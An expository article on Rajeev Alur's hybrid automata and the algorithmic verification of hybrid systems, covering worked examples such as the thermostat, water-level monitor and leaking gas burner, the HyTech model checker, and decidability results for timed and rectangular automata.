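# Rajeev Alur's hybrid automata and the algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems

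## What a hybrid automaton is and where the model came from

A hybrid automaton is a mathematical model of a system in which discrete control logic switches between laws of continuous change. The standard example is a thermostat. The room's temperature rises or falls smoothly until a switch flips and reverses its direction. Most systems of practical interest pair a digital controller with a physical process, as when a microprocessor regulates an engine's fuel injection. *Hybrid Automata* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1993) introduced the model under that name, and *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1995) developed it into a general framework for proving properties of such systems by computer. Rajeev Alur, the first author of both papers, worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories at the time and is now a professor at the University of Pennsylvania.

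The framework addresses a practical difficulty in designing digital controllers for physical equipment. In *Hybrid Systems*, which included the first of these papers, Grossman, Nerode and colleagues (1993) called mode switching the most common way to design such controllers. An aircraft's control system, for example, may have climbing, descending and level-flight modes, each with its own control law. Grossman and colleagues also called mode switching ad hoc, because it is hard to work out everything that even a small continuous system can do, and harder still to predict how a switching scheme will affect it.

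Engineers mostly rely on testing, which cannot cover every state of such a system because the state includes real numbers, such as altitude, speed or temperature, that can take infinitely many values even within a small range. As Alur (2011) points out in *Formal Verification of Hybrid Systems*, one simulation covers one choice of inputs. *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* makes the same argument about cars, which manufacturers cannot test exhaustively however much testing their budgets and deadlines allow. Tests will miss a fault that appears only when a signal arrives a tenth of a second later than in any of them.

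Proving that a system has no such faults takes a few ideas from computer science and calculus. A finite automaton is a graph with finitely many nodes; the system is at one node at a time and moves along the edges. A differential equation gives a quantity's rate of change in terms of current values, so a starting value normally determines how the quantity changes from then on. A safety property is a requirement that the system never enter a bad state. The reachability problem is to determine whether a system can get from a given starting state to a given target state. A system is safe exactly when no bad state is reachable from any state it can start in, so safety can be checked by solving the reachability problem.

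### The definition, on a thermostat

In the thermostat example of Alur and colleagues, a room that starts at temperature θ follows θe⁻ᴷᵗ when the heater is off and θe⁻ᴷᵗ + h(1 − e⁻ᴷᵗ) when it is on. K depends on the room and h on the heater's power, and the thermostat should keep the temperature between m and M. *HyTech*, by Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi, uses a version with numbers equivalent to K = 1, h = 5, m = 1 and M = 3, with time in minutes. The thermostat model has all six components of the 1995 definition.

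- Locations: a finite set of nodes, one for each discrete mode. The thermostat has two, "on" and "off".
- Variables: a finite set of real-valued quantities. Here there is one, the temperature *x*. A location together with a value for every variable makes up a state, for example (on, 1.5).
- Synchronization labels: names for jumps, which matter once several automata run side by side. The thermostat's are "turn on" and "turn off". A reserved label marks "stutter" transitions, which change nothing and which every location has.
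- Transitions: the edges of the graph. Each has a source, a target, a label and a relation between the variables' values before and after the jump. That relation usually takes the form of a guard, the condition under which the jump may happen, and a reset, the change it makes. The thermostat may jump from on to off when *x* = 3 and from off to on when *x* = 1, and neither jump alters *x*.
- Activities: for each location, the set of curves that the variables may follow there. A differential equation normally defines them. Here it is d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + 5 when the heater is on and d*x*/d*t* = −*x* when it is off.
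- Invariants: for each location, a condition that must hold for the system to stay there. Both locations have the invariant 1 ≤ *x* ≤ 3.

(The 1995 paper calls the whole object a "hybrid system". "Hybrid automaton" is the name that stuck.)

A guard permits a jump, while an invariant forces one because the system has to leave before the condition fails. In the numbered thermostat, both take effect at the same temperature, so the heater goes off at exactly 3 degrees. Henzinger, in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, describes a looser thermostat whose heater may come on once the temperature drops below 19 degrees and must come on by 18. The model doesn't specify where in that range the heater comes on, so the automaton has infinitely many possible behaviours from a single starting temperature. Much of the model's usefulness comes from this deliberate vagueness, because a proof about the automaton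 covers every physical thermostat that cools the same way and switches somewhere in that range.

A run is one such behaviour. It starts in some state and alternates between time steps and jumps. In a time step, the location stays fixed for some duration (possibly zero) while the variables follow one of the location's activities, and the invariant must hold throughout. In a jump, the system instantly takes a transition that its current values allow. A run may be finite or infinite.

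Suppose the thermostat starts with the heater on at 2 degrees. The temperature follows 5 − 3e⁻ᵗ and reaches 3 after ln 1.5, or about 0.41 minutes. The heater then switches off, and the temperature follows 3e⁻ᵗ down to 1, which takes ln 3, or about 1.10 minutes. The heater switches on again, and the temperature rises from 1 to 3 in ln 2, or about 0.69 minutes. This cycle of cooling and heating repeats about every 1.79 minutes.

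### Combining automata, and letting time pass

The definition includes parallel composition, so a designer can model a controller and its environment separately instead of drawing them as one large graph. A mechanical rule then combines the two automata into the closed loop. Each location of the combined automaton is a pair, with one location from each component. If both components have a label, they must take jumps with that label together. If only one has it, the other stutters, staying in its current location. While time passes, the variables must follow a curve that both components allow and that satisfies both invariants. Every run of the combined automaton, restricted to one component, is therefore a run of that component. Composition can remove behaviours but not add any, so a bad state that one component excludes on its own stays excluded in the closed loop.

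Henzinger models a railway crossing by combining three automata, for the train, the controller and the gate, through shared jump labels. The train travels at 40 to 50 metres per second until it is 1,000 metres from the gate. It then makes an "approach" jump, which it shares with the controller, and may slow to 30 metres per second. The controller has up to *u* seconds to respond with a "lower" jump, which it shares with the gate. The gate then swings from 90 degrees to 0 at 9 degrees per second. It must be shut whenever the train is within 10 metres, so the limit on *u* depends on both the train and the gate. The fastest train covers the 990 metres in 19.8 seconds and the gate takes 10 seconds to close, so the controller can take at most 9.8 seconds.

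The definition of a run allows infinitely many jumps in a finite period. For example, the first jump may come after half a second, the next a quarter of a second later, the next an eighth of a second after that, and so on, with the total never exceeding one second. If an automaton has no other way to continue, its run never gets past the first second, so it trivially satisfies any safety property about later times. Alur and colleagues say that a run diverges if it is infinite and its durations add up to infinity. They call a system "nonzeno" if every finite run can be extended to a divergent one. A nonzeno system may still have some runs with infinitely many jumps in a finite period.

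Henzinger observes that only nonzeno designs can be built, and that combining two nonzeno automata may produce one that is not nonzeno. A designer who has checked each component therefore still has to check the combination. Suppose one component must make a jump labelled *a* before a clock passes 1, and another allows *a* only once the clock reads at least 2. Each is nonzeno alone, but together they reach time 1 and can go no further.

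### The water-level monitor

One example in the 1995 paper is simple enough to verify by hand. A monitor switches a pump to keep the water in a tank between 1 and 12 inches. The level rises 1 inch per second with the pump on and falls 2 inches per second with it off. Signals to the pump take effect after 2 seconds, so the monitor signals "off" when the level reaches 10 inches and "on" when it drops to 5.

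The automaton has two variables, the level and a clock that measures how long ago the monitor sent its signal. It needs four locations rather than two, because "pump on" and "pump on, but the off signal is on its way" have different rules for leaving. The jumps that send a signal also reset the clock to zero. Starting at 1 inch with the pump on, a full cycle goes like this:

| Pump | Signal on its way | Level (inches) | What ends the stay | Duration |
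|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | None | 1 to 10 | Level reaches 10 | 9 s |
| On | "Off" | 10 to 12 | Clock reaches 2 | 2 s |
| Off | None | 12 to 5 | Level reaches 5 | 3.5 s |
| Off | "On" | 5 to 1 | Clock reaches 2 | 2 s |

After 16.5 seconds the system is back where it began, so the water level always stays between 1 and 12 inches. Any longer delay would take it outside that range. With a delay of 2.1 seconds, for example, the water would rise to 12.1 inches and fall to 0.8.

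Checking one cycle is enough for a proof here because each step of the automaton is fully determined. If the pump's rate could be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 inches per second, there would be many possible runs, and a proof would have to deal with sets of states instead of single ones. Alur and colleagues restrict the model so that a program can compute such sets step by step.

### Constant rates, clocks and stopwatches

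The restricted model is the linear hybrid automaton. In each location, every variable changes at a constant integer rate, which may differ between locations. Guards and invariants combine linear inequalities over the variables, and a jump may set a variable to any value between two linear expressions. The water-level monitor is a linear hybrid automaton. Henzinger and colleagues use a somewhat wider definition, in which the rates only have to satisfy linear inequalities, but the rates still cannot depend on the variables' values.

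The word "linear" is misleading here, because control engineers call a system linear if its differential equation is linear, as d*x*/d*t* = −*x* is. A linear hybrid automaton cannot contain that equation, because the rate depends on *x*. The thermostat, whose curves are exponentials, is therefore not a linear hybrid automaton. Alur notes in the 2011 overview that the models control engineers use most are not linear hybrid automata either.

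Timed automata are a special case of hybrid automata and came first. Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, whose earlier versions date from 1990 and 1991, added real-valued clocks to a finite automaton. All clocks run at rate 1, a transition may reset some of them to zero, and guards compare their values with constants. For example, a model of a channel that delivers each message 3 to 5 time units after receiving it can reset a clock on receipt and allow delivery only while the clock's value is between 3 and 5. Alur and Dill chose real-valued time because a tick fixed in advance limits how accurately a model can represent a physical process, although fixed ticks would have kept them within the ordinary theory of finite automata. Real-valued clocks make the number of states infinite, but an algorithm can still solve the reachability problem for every timed automaton, whereas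 no algorithm can do so for every linear hybrid automaton.

A stopwatch is a clock that can be paused, so its rate is 1 in some locations and 0 in others. The 1995 paper calls it an "integrator" because it accumulates the time the system spends in chosen locations. Henzinger and colleagues add one to their thermostat to express the requirement that the heater run for less than two thirds of the first 60 minutes. A clock measures the total time, and the stopwatch runs only while the heater is on. The bad states are those in which the clock reads 60 and the stopwatch reads 40 or more. The requirement holds because, given the durations worked out earlier, the heater is on for about 39 per cent of each cycle, well below two thirds.

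### Who introduced what

Alur wrote the 1993 paper with Costas Courcoubetis of the University of Crete and Thomas Henzinger and Pei-Hsin Ho of Cornell. It grew out of a workshop on hybrid systems at Lyngby, Denmark, in October 1992. The same volume contains a companion paper from Grenoble, *An approach to the description and analysis of hybrid systems*, by Xavier Nicollin, Alfredo Olivero, Joseph Sifakis and Sergio Yovine (1993). The two papers cite each other. Grossman and colleagues described the Grenoble group's work as closely related to hybrid automata, although it started from process algebra, a way of describing concurrent programs by equations.

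The two teams and Nicolas Halbwachs, nine people in all, wrote the 1995 paper. They describe it as essentially a synthesis of the two papers from the Lyngby volume and a 1994 paper by Halbwachs, Yann-Eric Proy and Pascal Raymond on approximating sets of states. Alur and colleagues say the model was inspired by the phase transition systems of Oded Maler, Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli and by earlier work from Grenoble. They present it as a generalization of timed automata, for which they cite Alur and Dill among others.

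Prize committees have been less careful. The citation in *2024 Knuth Prize* (2024), from SIGACT, the Association for Computing Machinery's theory group, calls Alur's work with Henzinger "the first to formalize the computation model for hybrid systems". That claim is hard to reconcile with the 1995 paper, which itself draws on the work of Maler, Manna and Pnueli, who had published a formal model in 1992. The European Association for Theoretical Computer Science (EATCS, 2025) is more accurate in crediting Alur with introducing timed and hybrid automata "in collaboration with Dill, Henzinger, and others". Henzinger cites both 1993 papers and the 1995 paper for the definition of a hybrid automaton.

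## How a program computes the reachable states

Alur and colleagues describe sets of states by linear inequalities, such as 1 ≤ *y* ≤ 12, so that a program can handle infinitely many states at once. A finite list of linear inequalities that must all hold defines a convex polyhedron, which is a range of values when there is one variable and a polygon (possibly unbounded) when there are two. For each location, the program stores a finite union of these polyhedra.

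Two operations on these sets match the two ways in which a state can change.

- Forward time closure, written ⟨P⟩↗, gives every state that the system can reach from a state in P by letting time pass while the invariant holds. P itself is included, because the time can be zero.
- The postcondition, post[P], gives every state that a single jump can produce from a state in P. The guard must hold before the jump and the new location's invariant after it.

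Both operations turn unions of polyhedra into unions of polyhedra. A variable that starts at *x* and changes at rate *k* has the value *x* + *kt* after time *t*, so the new set contains the values that satisfy a list of linear inequalities for some starting point in P and some *t* ≥ 0. Eliminating the starting point and *t* leaves linear inequalities in only the new values. This works because the rates are constant, whereas the thermostat's exponentials would produce sets with curved edges.

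If I is the set of initial states, the reachable states are the smallest set X that satisfies

X = ⟨I ∪ post[X]⟩↗

The program starts with ⟨I⟩↗. In each round it adds every state that can be reached by one more jump followed by some passage of time. It stops when a round adds no states.

If the program stops, its answer is exact. Each round adds only states that some run reaches, so X never contains an unreachable state. Once a round adds nothing, neither a jump nor the passage of time leads out of X. Every run starts in X and therefore stays there, so X contains every reachable state.

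The program is, however, only a semidecision procedure. Its answer is correct if it stops, but it may never stop, because the reachability problem for linear hybrid automata is undecidable. If a bad state is reachable, some run reaches it after finitely many jumps, and the program finds it after that many rounds, so the program can run forever only if the system is safe.

### The leaking gas burner

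The 1995 paper's main worked example is a gas burner that sometimes leaks. Each leak lasts at most 1 second, and at least 30 seconds pass before the next one starts. The burner must not leak for more than a twentieth of any period of at least 60 seconds.

The automaton has two locations, "leaking" and "not leaking", and three variables. Clock *x* measures the time spent in the current location, clock *y* the total time, and stopwatch *z* the total time spent leaking. The burner starts in "leaking" with all three at zero. Starting at the beginning of a leak allows the most leakage in a given time, so a proof for this case covers every other starting moment. The bad states are those with *y* ≥ 60 and 20*z* > *y*.

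Forward analysis begins with these sets (no variable is ever negative):

| Stage | Reachable values |
|---|---|
| First leak | *x* = *y* = *z* ≤ 1 |
| First pause | *z* ≤ 1, *y* = *x* + *z* |
| Second leak | *x* ≤ 1, 0 ≤ *z* − *x* ≤ 1, *y* ≥ *z* + 30 |
| Second pause | *z* ≤ 2, *y* ≥ *x* + *z* + 30 |

The second row shows both operations. The jump out of "leaking" resets *x* to 0 and leaves *y* = *z* ≤ 1. After *t* more seconds, *x* equals *t*, *y* has grown by *t*, and *z* has not changed, so *y* = *x* + *z*.

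After *i* complete pauses, the burner has leaked for at most *i* + 1 seconds and has been leak-free for at least 30*i* seconds, so *z* ≤ *i* + 1 and *y* ≥ *z* + 30*i*. A person can prove this for every *i* by induction, but the program can't. It never stops, because each further leak adds new states. Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi correctly report this in *A User Guide to HyTech*, although Alur and colleagues say that the forward procedure terminates on this example.

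The requirement follows from the two inequalities. After at most one complete pause, the burner has leaked for at most 2 seconds, and the limit for a period of 60 seconds is 3. After two or more pauses, *y* − 20*z* is at least 30*i* − 19(*i* + 1) = 11*i* − 19, which is at least 3. The burner comes closest to the limit after 63 seconds, when it may have leaked for 3 seconds and the limit is 3.15.

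Alur and colleagues then reduce the infinite family of sets to a single formula. For "leaking", it requires *x* ≤ 1 and either *x* = *y* = *z*, or *x* ≤ *z* and *y* + 30*x* ≥ 31*z*. The formula includes some unreachable states, although they present it as exact. One is *x* = 0, *y* = 16, *z* = 0.5, in which a second leak begins 16 seconds after the start. The burner had already leaked for half a second and then had to pause for 30, so the second leak cannot begin before 30.5 seconds. The error comes from allowing the number of pauses to be a fraction. The proof still holds because the larger set also satisfies the requirement. The formula implies *z* ≤ (*y* + 30)/31, which is less than *y*/20 once *y* passes 54.6.

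### Working backwards from the bad states

The same method also runs in reverse. The program starts with the bad states and repeatedly adds the states from which a jump or the passage of time leads into the set. If this stops without taking in an initial state, the system is safe. For the gas burner it does stop. In "leaking", where *x* ≤ 1, it finds these sets:

| Step | States from which a bad state is reachable | Condition that the initial state fails |
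|---|---|---|
| 0 | *y* − *x* ≥ 59 and 20*z* − 19*x* − *y* > −19 | 0 ≥ 59 |
| 1 | *z* − *x* > 2 and 20*z* − 19*x* − *y* > −19 | 0 > 2 |
| 2 | *z* − *x* > 1 and 20*z* − 19*x* − *y* > −8 | 0 > 1 |
| 4 | *z* − *x* > 0 and 20*z* − 19*x* − *y* > 3 | 0 > 0 |
| 6 | *z* − *x* > −1 and 20*z* − 19*x* − *y* > 14 | 0 > 14 |

Steps 3 and 5 change only the sets for "not leaking", and step 7 adds nothing in either location. The last number in each condition rises by 11 at a time because a full leak of 1 second raises 20*z* − *y* by 19, while a pause of 30 seconds lowers it by 30. So for each cycle further back, the burner must already be 11 closer to breaking the limit. Eventually the only states left are those that have already broken it.

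The user guide reports that backward analysis stops after seven iterations only if the model includes the condition that the three variables are never negative. Without that condition, the program keeps finding new predecessors with negative times. Henzinger and colleagues add that it is hard to tell in advance whether forward or backward analysis will work better.

### Forcing the program to stop

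When neither the forward nor the backward computation stops, Alur and colleagues instead compute an overapproximation, a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps others. They take the method from abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing ordinary programs.

The first is the convex hull, the smallest convex polyhedron that contains all the polyhedra for a location. The program stores this one polyhedron instead of the several it contains. If *x* can be 0 or 1, for example, it records 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1. This makes the sets much easier to compare, since there is no easy way to decide whether one union of polyhedra lies inside another.

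The second is widening, which estimates the limit of a growing sequence of polyhedra. Roughly, the program keeps the inequalities of the old polyhedron that the new one also satisfies and drops the rest. Suppose a triangle given by 0 ≤ *y* ≤ *x* and *x* + *y* ≤ 4 grows in the next round until *x* + *y* can be as large as 6. Widening drops the upper bound on *x* + *y* and leaves the infinite wedge 0 ≤ *y* ≤ *x*. Because a polyhedron has finitely many inequalities, the sequence must stop growing. The program needs to widen at only one location in each loop of the graph.

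On the gas burner, widening at "leaking" turns *x* = *y* = *z* ≤ 1 into *x* ≤ 1, *x* ≤ *z* and 31*z* ≤ *y* + 30*x* in the second round, and the third round changes nothing. The old set already satisfied the last inequality, because *x*, *y* and *z* were equal there. The result is the same set that the compressed formula gives for "leaking", including the impossible leak at 16 seconds. The computation took 0.2 seconds on a Sun workstation and required no induction by hand. Analyzing the water-level monitor took 0.4 seconds and confirmed that the level stays between 1 and 12 inches.

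A system is safe if an overapproximation of its reachable states contains no bad state. If the overapproximation does contain one, the system may still be safe, because the approximation may have added that state. The user then has to compute a tighter approximation or look for an actual run that reaches the bad state.

The method can also find conditions that nobody supplied. Alur and colleagues tried it on Fischer's mutual-exclusion protocol, which keeps two processes from using a shared resource at the same time. Each process waits until a shared variable *k* is 0 and then writes its own number into *k*, which takes at most *a* time units. It then waits at least *b* more units and uses the resource only if *k* still holds its number. A slow write can let both processes use the resource at once. If both see *k* = 0, the second may write its number, wait, check *k* and start using the resource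 before the first has finished writing. The first then overwrites *k*, waits, finds its own number there and uses the resource too.

The analysis treated *a* and *b* as unknown constants. In 0.3 seconds it showed that both processes can proceed at the same time only if *a* ≥ *b*, so the protocol is safe whenever *a* < *b*. If the second process's clock runs 1.1 times as fast as the first's, the second process waits only *b*/1.1 units of the first's time, and the analysis showed that the protocol is safe if *a* < 10*b*/11.

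### Minimization and temporal logic

Minimization tries to build a finite automaton that behaves like the infinite one in every way that matters for the requirement. The program first divides the states of each location into good and bad. It then splits any region in which some states can move to another region in one step and others can't. If no such region remains, all states within a region can move to the same regions, and ordinary graph search is enough to check safety. For the water-level monitor, the program starts with eight regions and has 14 after six splits. It marks six of these as reachable, none of them bad. This procedure may also run forever, because some automata need infinitely many regions.

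Some requirements go beyond avoiding bad states, for example that an alarm must always sound within 5 seconds of a fault. They can be written in timed computation tree logic (TCTL), which can express that something happens on some run or on every run, possibly within a time limit. To check that an event always happens within *c* seconds, the program adds a clock and works backwards from the states in which the clock has passed *c*. It collects every state from which a run can reach them without the event happening, and the requirement holds in all other states. The method assumes a nonzeno system, since otherwise a run could continue without time ever reaching the deadline. In *Automatic Symbolic Verification of Embedded Systems*, Alur, Henzinger and Ho (1996) used a logic that also has stopwatches, which can express limits on accumulated time such as the gas burner's.

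### Cooling a reactor

In the 1995 paper's reactor example, two control rods cool a reactor tank, one at a time. The coolant heats up by 6 degrees per time unit when neither rod is in use. When it reaches 15 degrees, the controller uses one of the rods until the temperature falls to 3 degrees. Rod 1 cools the coolant by 4 degrees per time unit and rod 2 by 3. After use, a rod needs a recovery time *T* before the controller can move it again. If the coolant reaches 15 degrees while neither rod is ready, the reactor has to shut down, so whether a shutdown happens can depend on *T*.

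Heating the coolant from 3 to 15 degrees takes 2 time units, cooling it back down with rod 1 takes 3, and cooling it with rod 2 takes 4. If *T* is more than 2, the rod just used is not ready when the coolant next reaches 15 degrees, so the rods have to alternate. Rod 1 then rests for 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 time units, while the coolant heats up, rod 2 cools it, and it heats up again. Rod 2 rests for 2 + 3 + 2 = 7. The reactor therefore avoids shutdown exactly when *T* is at most 7.

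Alur and colleagues checked *T* = 6 and *T* = 8 with KRONOS, a model checker from Grenoble designed for timed automata. A model checker is a program that automatically tests whether a model meets a requirement. KRONOS worked backwards from the shutdown location, collecting the states that can lead to it. With *T* = 6, the set stopped growing at the fourth iteration and contained no initial state, so shutdown is unreachable. With *T* = 8, the set grew until the eighth iteration and then contained every state that the invariants allow, so the reactor can end up in shutdown from any of them. The paper reports a running time of 0.033 seconds for each check.

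Another small example in the paper took longer. It models a billiard ball that rebounds from the sides of a table without slowing down. On a 13 by 10 table, KRONOS needed 55 iterations and 6.69 seconds to find all the positions from which the ball eventually hits a second ball.

### HyTech

The Cornell group built these procedures into HyTech, a model checker for linear hybrid automata. The first version ran entirely in Mathematica, a program for symbolic algebra, and was slow. The second used Halbwachs's library for computing with polyhedra for part of the work and was about ten times as fast. The third, released in August 1995, dropped Mathematica, and Henzinger and colleagues reported that it was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as the second.

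HyTech's most useful addition was to make the search for safe parameter values routine. The user leaves a number in the design open, and HyTech treats it as a variable that never changes. It computes the reachable bad states and then eliminates all the other variables. This leaves a condition on the open number that holds exactly for the unsafe values, provided that the computation stops and the user hasn't asked for approximation. For a version of the railway crossing with distances in feet, HyTech took 1.72 seconds to find that the controller must respond in less than 9.8 seconds, which agrees with the limit found earlier by hand. For Fischer's protocol with drifting clocks, one running at 0.8 to 1 times the true rate and the other at 1 to 1.1 times, it found the condition *a* < 8*b*/11.

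In a second crossing example, the unknown is the distance at which a sensor detects the train. After detection, the train travels at up to 50 metres per time unit. The gate closes when the controller's clock reads 5, but that clock may run 10 per cent slow, so closing can take 5/0.9, or about 5.56, time units. The gate must be shut before the train is within 10 metres. Henzinger and colleagues report that HyTech computes a minimum distance of 287 7/9 metres, which is 50 × 5/0.9 + 10.

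When a requirement fails, HyTech prints an error trace, a timed sequence of steps from an initial state to a bad one. The trace can be a false alarm if the model is an approximation. HyTech cannot represent the thermostat's exponential curves, so Henzinger and colleagues let the temperature rise at any rate from 2 to 4 degrees per minute and fall at any rate from 1 to 3. They asked whether the heater could be on for two thirds of the first two minutes. HyTech produced a trace in which it is on for 1.33 minutes, with the temperature always rising as slowly and falling as fast as the model's ranges allow. The original thermostat heats for only about 0.9 minutes in that time, so the trace is a false alarm.

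In *Modelling and Verification using Linear Hybrid Automata*, Müller and Stauner tried HyTech on a system that BMW was developing to control the height of a car's chassis. The system pumps air into the suspension at each wheel or lets air out, with one compressor and one escape valve for all four wheels. HyTech verified several safety properties, but only after Müller and Stauner drastically simplified the system. Their model covers one wheel and two driving modes, and it replaces the differential equation of the filter that smooths the height readings with six locations, each with its own range of rates.

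Each of the replacement's six locations has an invariant that limits the difference between the true height and the filtered one. If another automaton makes the height jump, as when the car hits a kerb, the invariant can rule out the jump, although the original filter would allow it. The combined model then leaves out something the real system can do, so a proof that the model is safe would not show that the real system is safe. Müller and Stauner fixed this by adding transitions that let the filter change location at the same moment as the jump.

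HyTech reached its limits quickly, so its user guide advises starting with as few components, locations and variables as possible and adding detail only once that works. HyTech builds every combination of locations, including those that no run can reach, so ten components with three locations each would give 59,049 combinations. Awkward constants also slow it down and can keep it from stopping. The guide suggests rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which gives another overapproximation.

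For timed automata, Henzinger and colleagues themselves recommend specialized tools such as KRONOS or Uppaal. *Audio & Video Components (cont.) Philips Protocol*, a lecture slide from Aalborg University, one of the two universities behind Uppaal, compares run times on a Philips protocol for connecting stereo equipment. It lists seven hours for the first automated proof, done with HyTech in 1995, and eight seconds for Uppaal's proof the same year. For systems whose difficulty lies mainly in their differential equations, Henzinger and colleagues recommend numerical tools, because replacing the equations with ranges of constant rates is likely to be too crude.

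## Which hybrid automata can be decided and which cannot

Alur and colleagues showed that reachability for linear hybrid automata is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly and always stop. HyTech can therefore run forever even when the program has no bug. A verifier can still settle particular automata, as backward analysis did for the gas burner.

Forward search finds every reachable bad state, so the difficulty lies only in proving systems safe. If a second program could confirm the safety of every safe linear hybrid automaton, running it alongside forward search would decide safety in every case, but this problem is undecidable. Any sound method for proving linear hybrid automata safe must therefore fail on some that are safe.

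Timed automata are decidable. Alur and Dill's algorithm groups the infinitely many combinations of clock values into finitely many regions. Two combinations are in the same region if their whole-number parts agree, their fractional parts come in the same order, and the same clocks have whole-number values. Once a clock passes the largest constant in any guard, its exact value no longer matters. From any two combinations in the same region, the same guards become true in the same order.

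With *n* clocks and a largest constant *K*, each location has roughly *n*! × *K*ⁿ regions. Ten clocks and a constant of 100 give about 4 × 10²⁶, far too many to list. But a search can move from region to region without storing them all, and each region takes only on the order of a hundred bits to store. Reachability for timed automata is PSPACE-complete, which means that an algorithm can solve it with memory polynomial in the size of the automaton, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in polynomial memory. The time needed can still grow exponentially.

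### Clocks that run at different rates

The 1995 paper contains three theorems about systems whose variables are not perfect clocks. In the simplest case, each clock has its own constant rate and guards compare it only with constants. Reachability stays decidable because rescaling turns such a system into a timed automaton. For example, a clock that runs at rate 3 and has the guard *x* ≥ 6 becomes an ordinary clock with the guard *x* ≥ 2. Both guards become true 2 time units after a reset.

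Rescaling fails if guards compare clocks with each other. If *x* runs at rate 2 and *y* at rate 3, the guard *x* = *y* becomes 2*x* = 3*y*, which a timed automaton cannot test. Alur and colleagues proved that reachability is undecidable for these systems, even with only two different rates.

Their proof uses two-counter machines, which have a finite program and two counters that each hold a non-negative whole number. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or jump to another line depending on whether it is 0. In *Reachability analysis*, Mitra gives a seven-line program that multiplies 2 by 3. It sets the first counter to 2, then repeatedly adds 3 to the second and subtracts 1 from the first until the first is 0. Marvin Minsky proved in 1967 that no algorithm can determine, for every two-counter machine, whether it ever halts.

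Given any counter machine, Alur and colleagues construct an automaton that can reach a certain location if and only if the machine halts. The automaton's location represents the current line of the program. A clock *y* resets whenever it reaches 1, which divides time into rounds of length 1, and the automaton simulates one instruction per round. Each counter has a clock *x* of rate 1 whose value at the start of a round is 1/2ⁿ if the count is *n*, so a count of 0 gives 1 and a count of 3 gives 1/8. To test for 0, a guard checks whether *x* = 1 at the start of the round.

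To keep a count unchanged, the automaton resets *x* to 0 when *x* reaches 1. If *x* starts at 1/8, the reset happens after 7/8 of the round, and *x* is back at 1/8 when the round ends.

Adding 1 to a count of 3 means getting *x* from 1/8 to 1/16:

1. After 7/8 of the round, *x* reaches 1. At that moment the automaton resets another ordinary clock, *z*, which will read 1/8 at the end of the round.
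2. At some point in the remaining 1/8, the automaton resets *x* together with a clock *z*′ that runs at rate 2. The model leaves the exact moment open.
3. At the end of the round, a guard requires *z* = *z*′.

If step 2 happens *s* time units before the end, *x* finishes at *s* and *z*′ at 2*s*. The guard holds only if 2*s* = 1/8, so the new value of *x* must be 1/16. Runs that reset the clocks at any other moment cannot pass the guard.

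Subtracting 1 works in reverse. The automaton resets *x* and *z*′ together 1/8 of a time unit before the round starts, so *z*′ equals 1/4 at the start. A guard then requires *z*, reset at some earlier moment, to equal 1/4 too. The automaton next resets *x* when *z* reaches 1, so *x* ends the round at 1/4, which represents a count of 2.

An algorithm for reachability would therefore also solve Minsky's problem, which no algorithm can solve, so reachability is undecidable. The counts can grow without limit even though *x* never exceeds 1, because *x* can take infinitely many values between 0 and 1.

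The remaining theorem is that reachability is also undecidable for hybrid automata with stopwatches, even if guards compare the stopwatches only with constants. Alur and colleagues cite an earlier proof of this by Kārlis Čerāns.

### Initialized rectangular automata

Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues set out to find the exact boundary between decidable and undecidable hybrid automata in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1998, first presented in 1995). They studied rectangular automata, in which each variable's rate can vary freely within an interval. In their example, the water level in a tank falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve. Guards, invariants and resets also use a separate interval for each variable, so they never compare two variables.

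A rectangular automaton is initialized if every jump that changes a variable's range of rates also gives that variable a new value, chosen from a fixed interval. Henzinger and colleagues proved that reachability is decidable for all such automata by translating them into timed automata.

The translation replaces each variable with two, one for its lowest possible value and one for its highest. If the water starts at 10 centimetres and rises at between 1 and 3 centimetres per second, the lower variable grows at rate 1 and the upper one at rate 3, so after 4 seconds they are 14 and 22. If the system then makes a jump that requires a level of at least 18, the level must have been between 18 and 22, so the translation raises the lower variable to 18 and leaves the upper one at 22. Each new variable has a single rate in each location, and its rate changes only when it also receives a known value.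 Rescaling then turns the moving variables into ordinary clocks. A variable that stands still can have only finitely many values, which the translation stores in the locations.

An automaton with *n* variables becomes a timed automaton with 2*n* + 1 clocks, where the extra clock handles strict and infinite bounds. Reachability is again PSPACE-complete, so varying rates do not raise the worst-case complexity class. The result also guarantees that HyTech's search stops on these automata, though those whose variables can grow without bound need a quick preprocessing step first.

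However, initialization is a severe restriction. A tank that both fills and drains is not initialized, because its water level does not jump to a new value when a valve turns. The condition suits inaccurate clocks much better, because a clock that always runs at 0.9 to 1.1 times the true rate never changes its range of rates. Henzinger and colleagues give communication protocols as examples, including the Philips protocol that HyTech verified.

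### How little it takes to lose decidability

Henzinger and colleagues also showed that slightly weaker restrictions are not enough. Each of these additions to a timed automaton makes reachability undecidable:

| Addition | Condition it violates |
|---|---|
| One variable that switches between two different rates and keeps its value | Initialization |
| One variable with a constant rate other than 1, and guards that compare variables | Independent values |
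| One variable with a constant rate other than 1, and jumps that copy one variable to another | Independent values |
| Three variables whose rates lie between 1 and 2 and always keep the same order | Independent rates |

A stopwatch switches between rates 1 and 0, so the first row covers a timed automaton with a single stopwatch. Čerāns had needed three.

The proof again simulates a two-counter machine, this time with rounds of length 4 and a count of *n* stored as 2¹⁻ⁿ. To subtract 1 from a count of 3, the automaton has to double a clock value of 1/4. It first copies the value to the stopwatch, which it resets when the clock reaches 4 and restarts from 0. In the next round, the stopwatch stays at 1/4 until the clock reaches 4 again, which takes 3.75 time units. The stopwatch then runs for the remaining 0.25 and ends at 1/2, which represents a count of 2. To add 1, the automaton resets another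 clock at an arbitrary moment, doubles its value in the same way and checks that the result equals the old value.

This matters in practice because requirements on accumulated time, such as the gas burner's, need a stopwatch. Researchers had already found decidable cases with one stopwatch, but only under strong side conditions.

### Are infinitely precise clocks to blame?

These proofs depend on exact equality between real numbers. In the 1995 construction, a count of 50 is represented by a clock reading of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, so even a tiny error would corrupt it. Martin Fränzle suggested in 1999 that undecidability might come from this unrealistic precision, and that a model allowing small errors could therefore avoid it.

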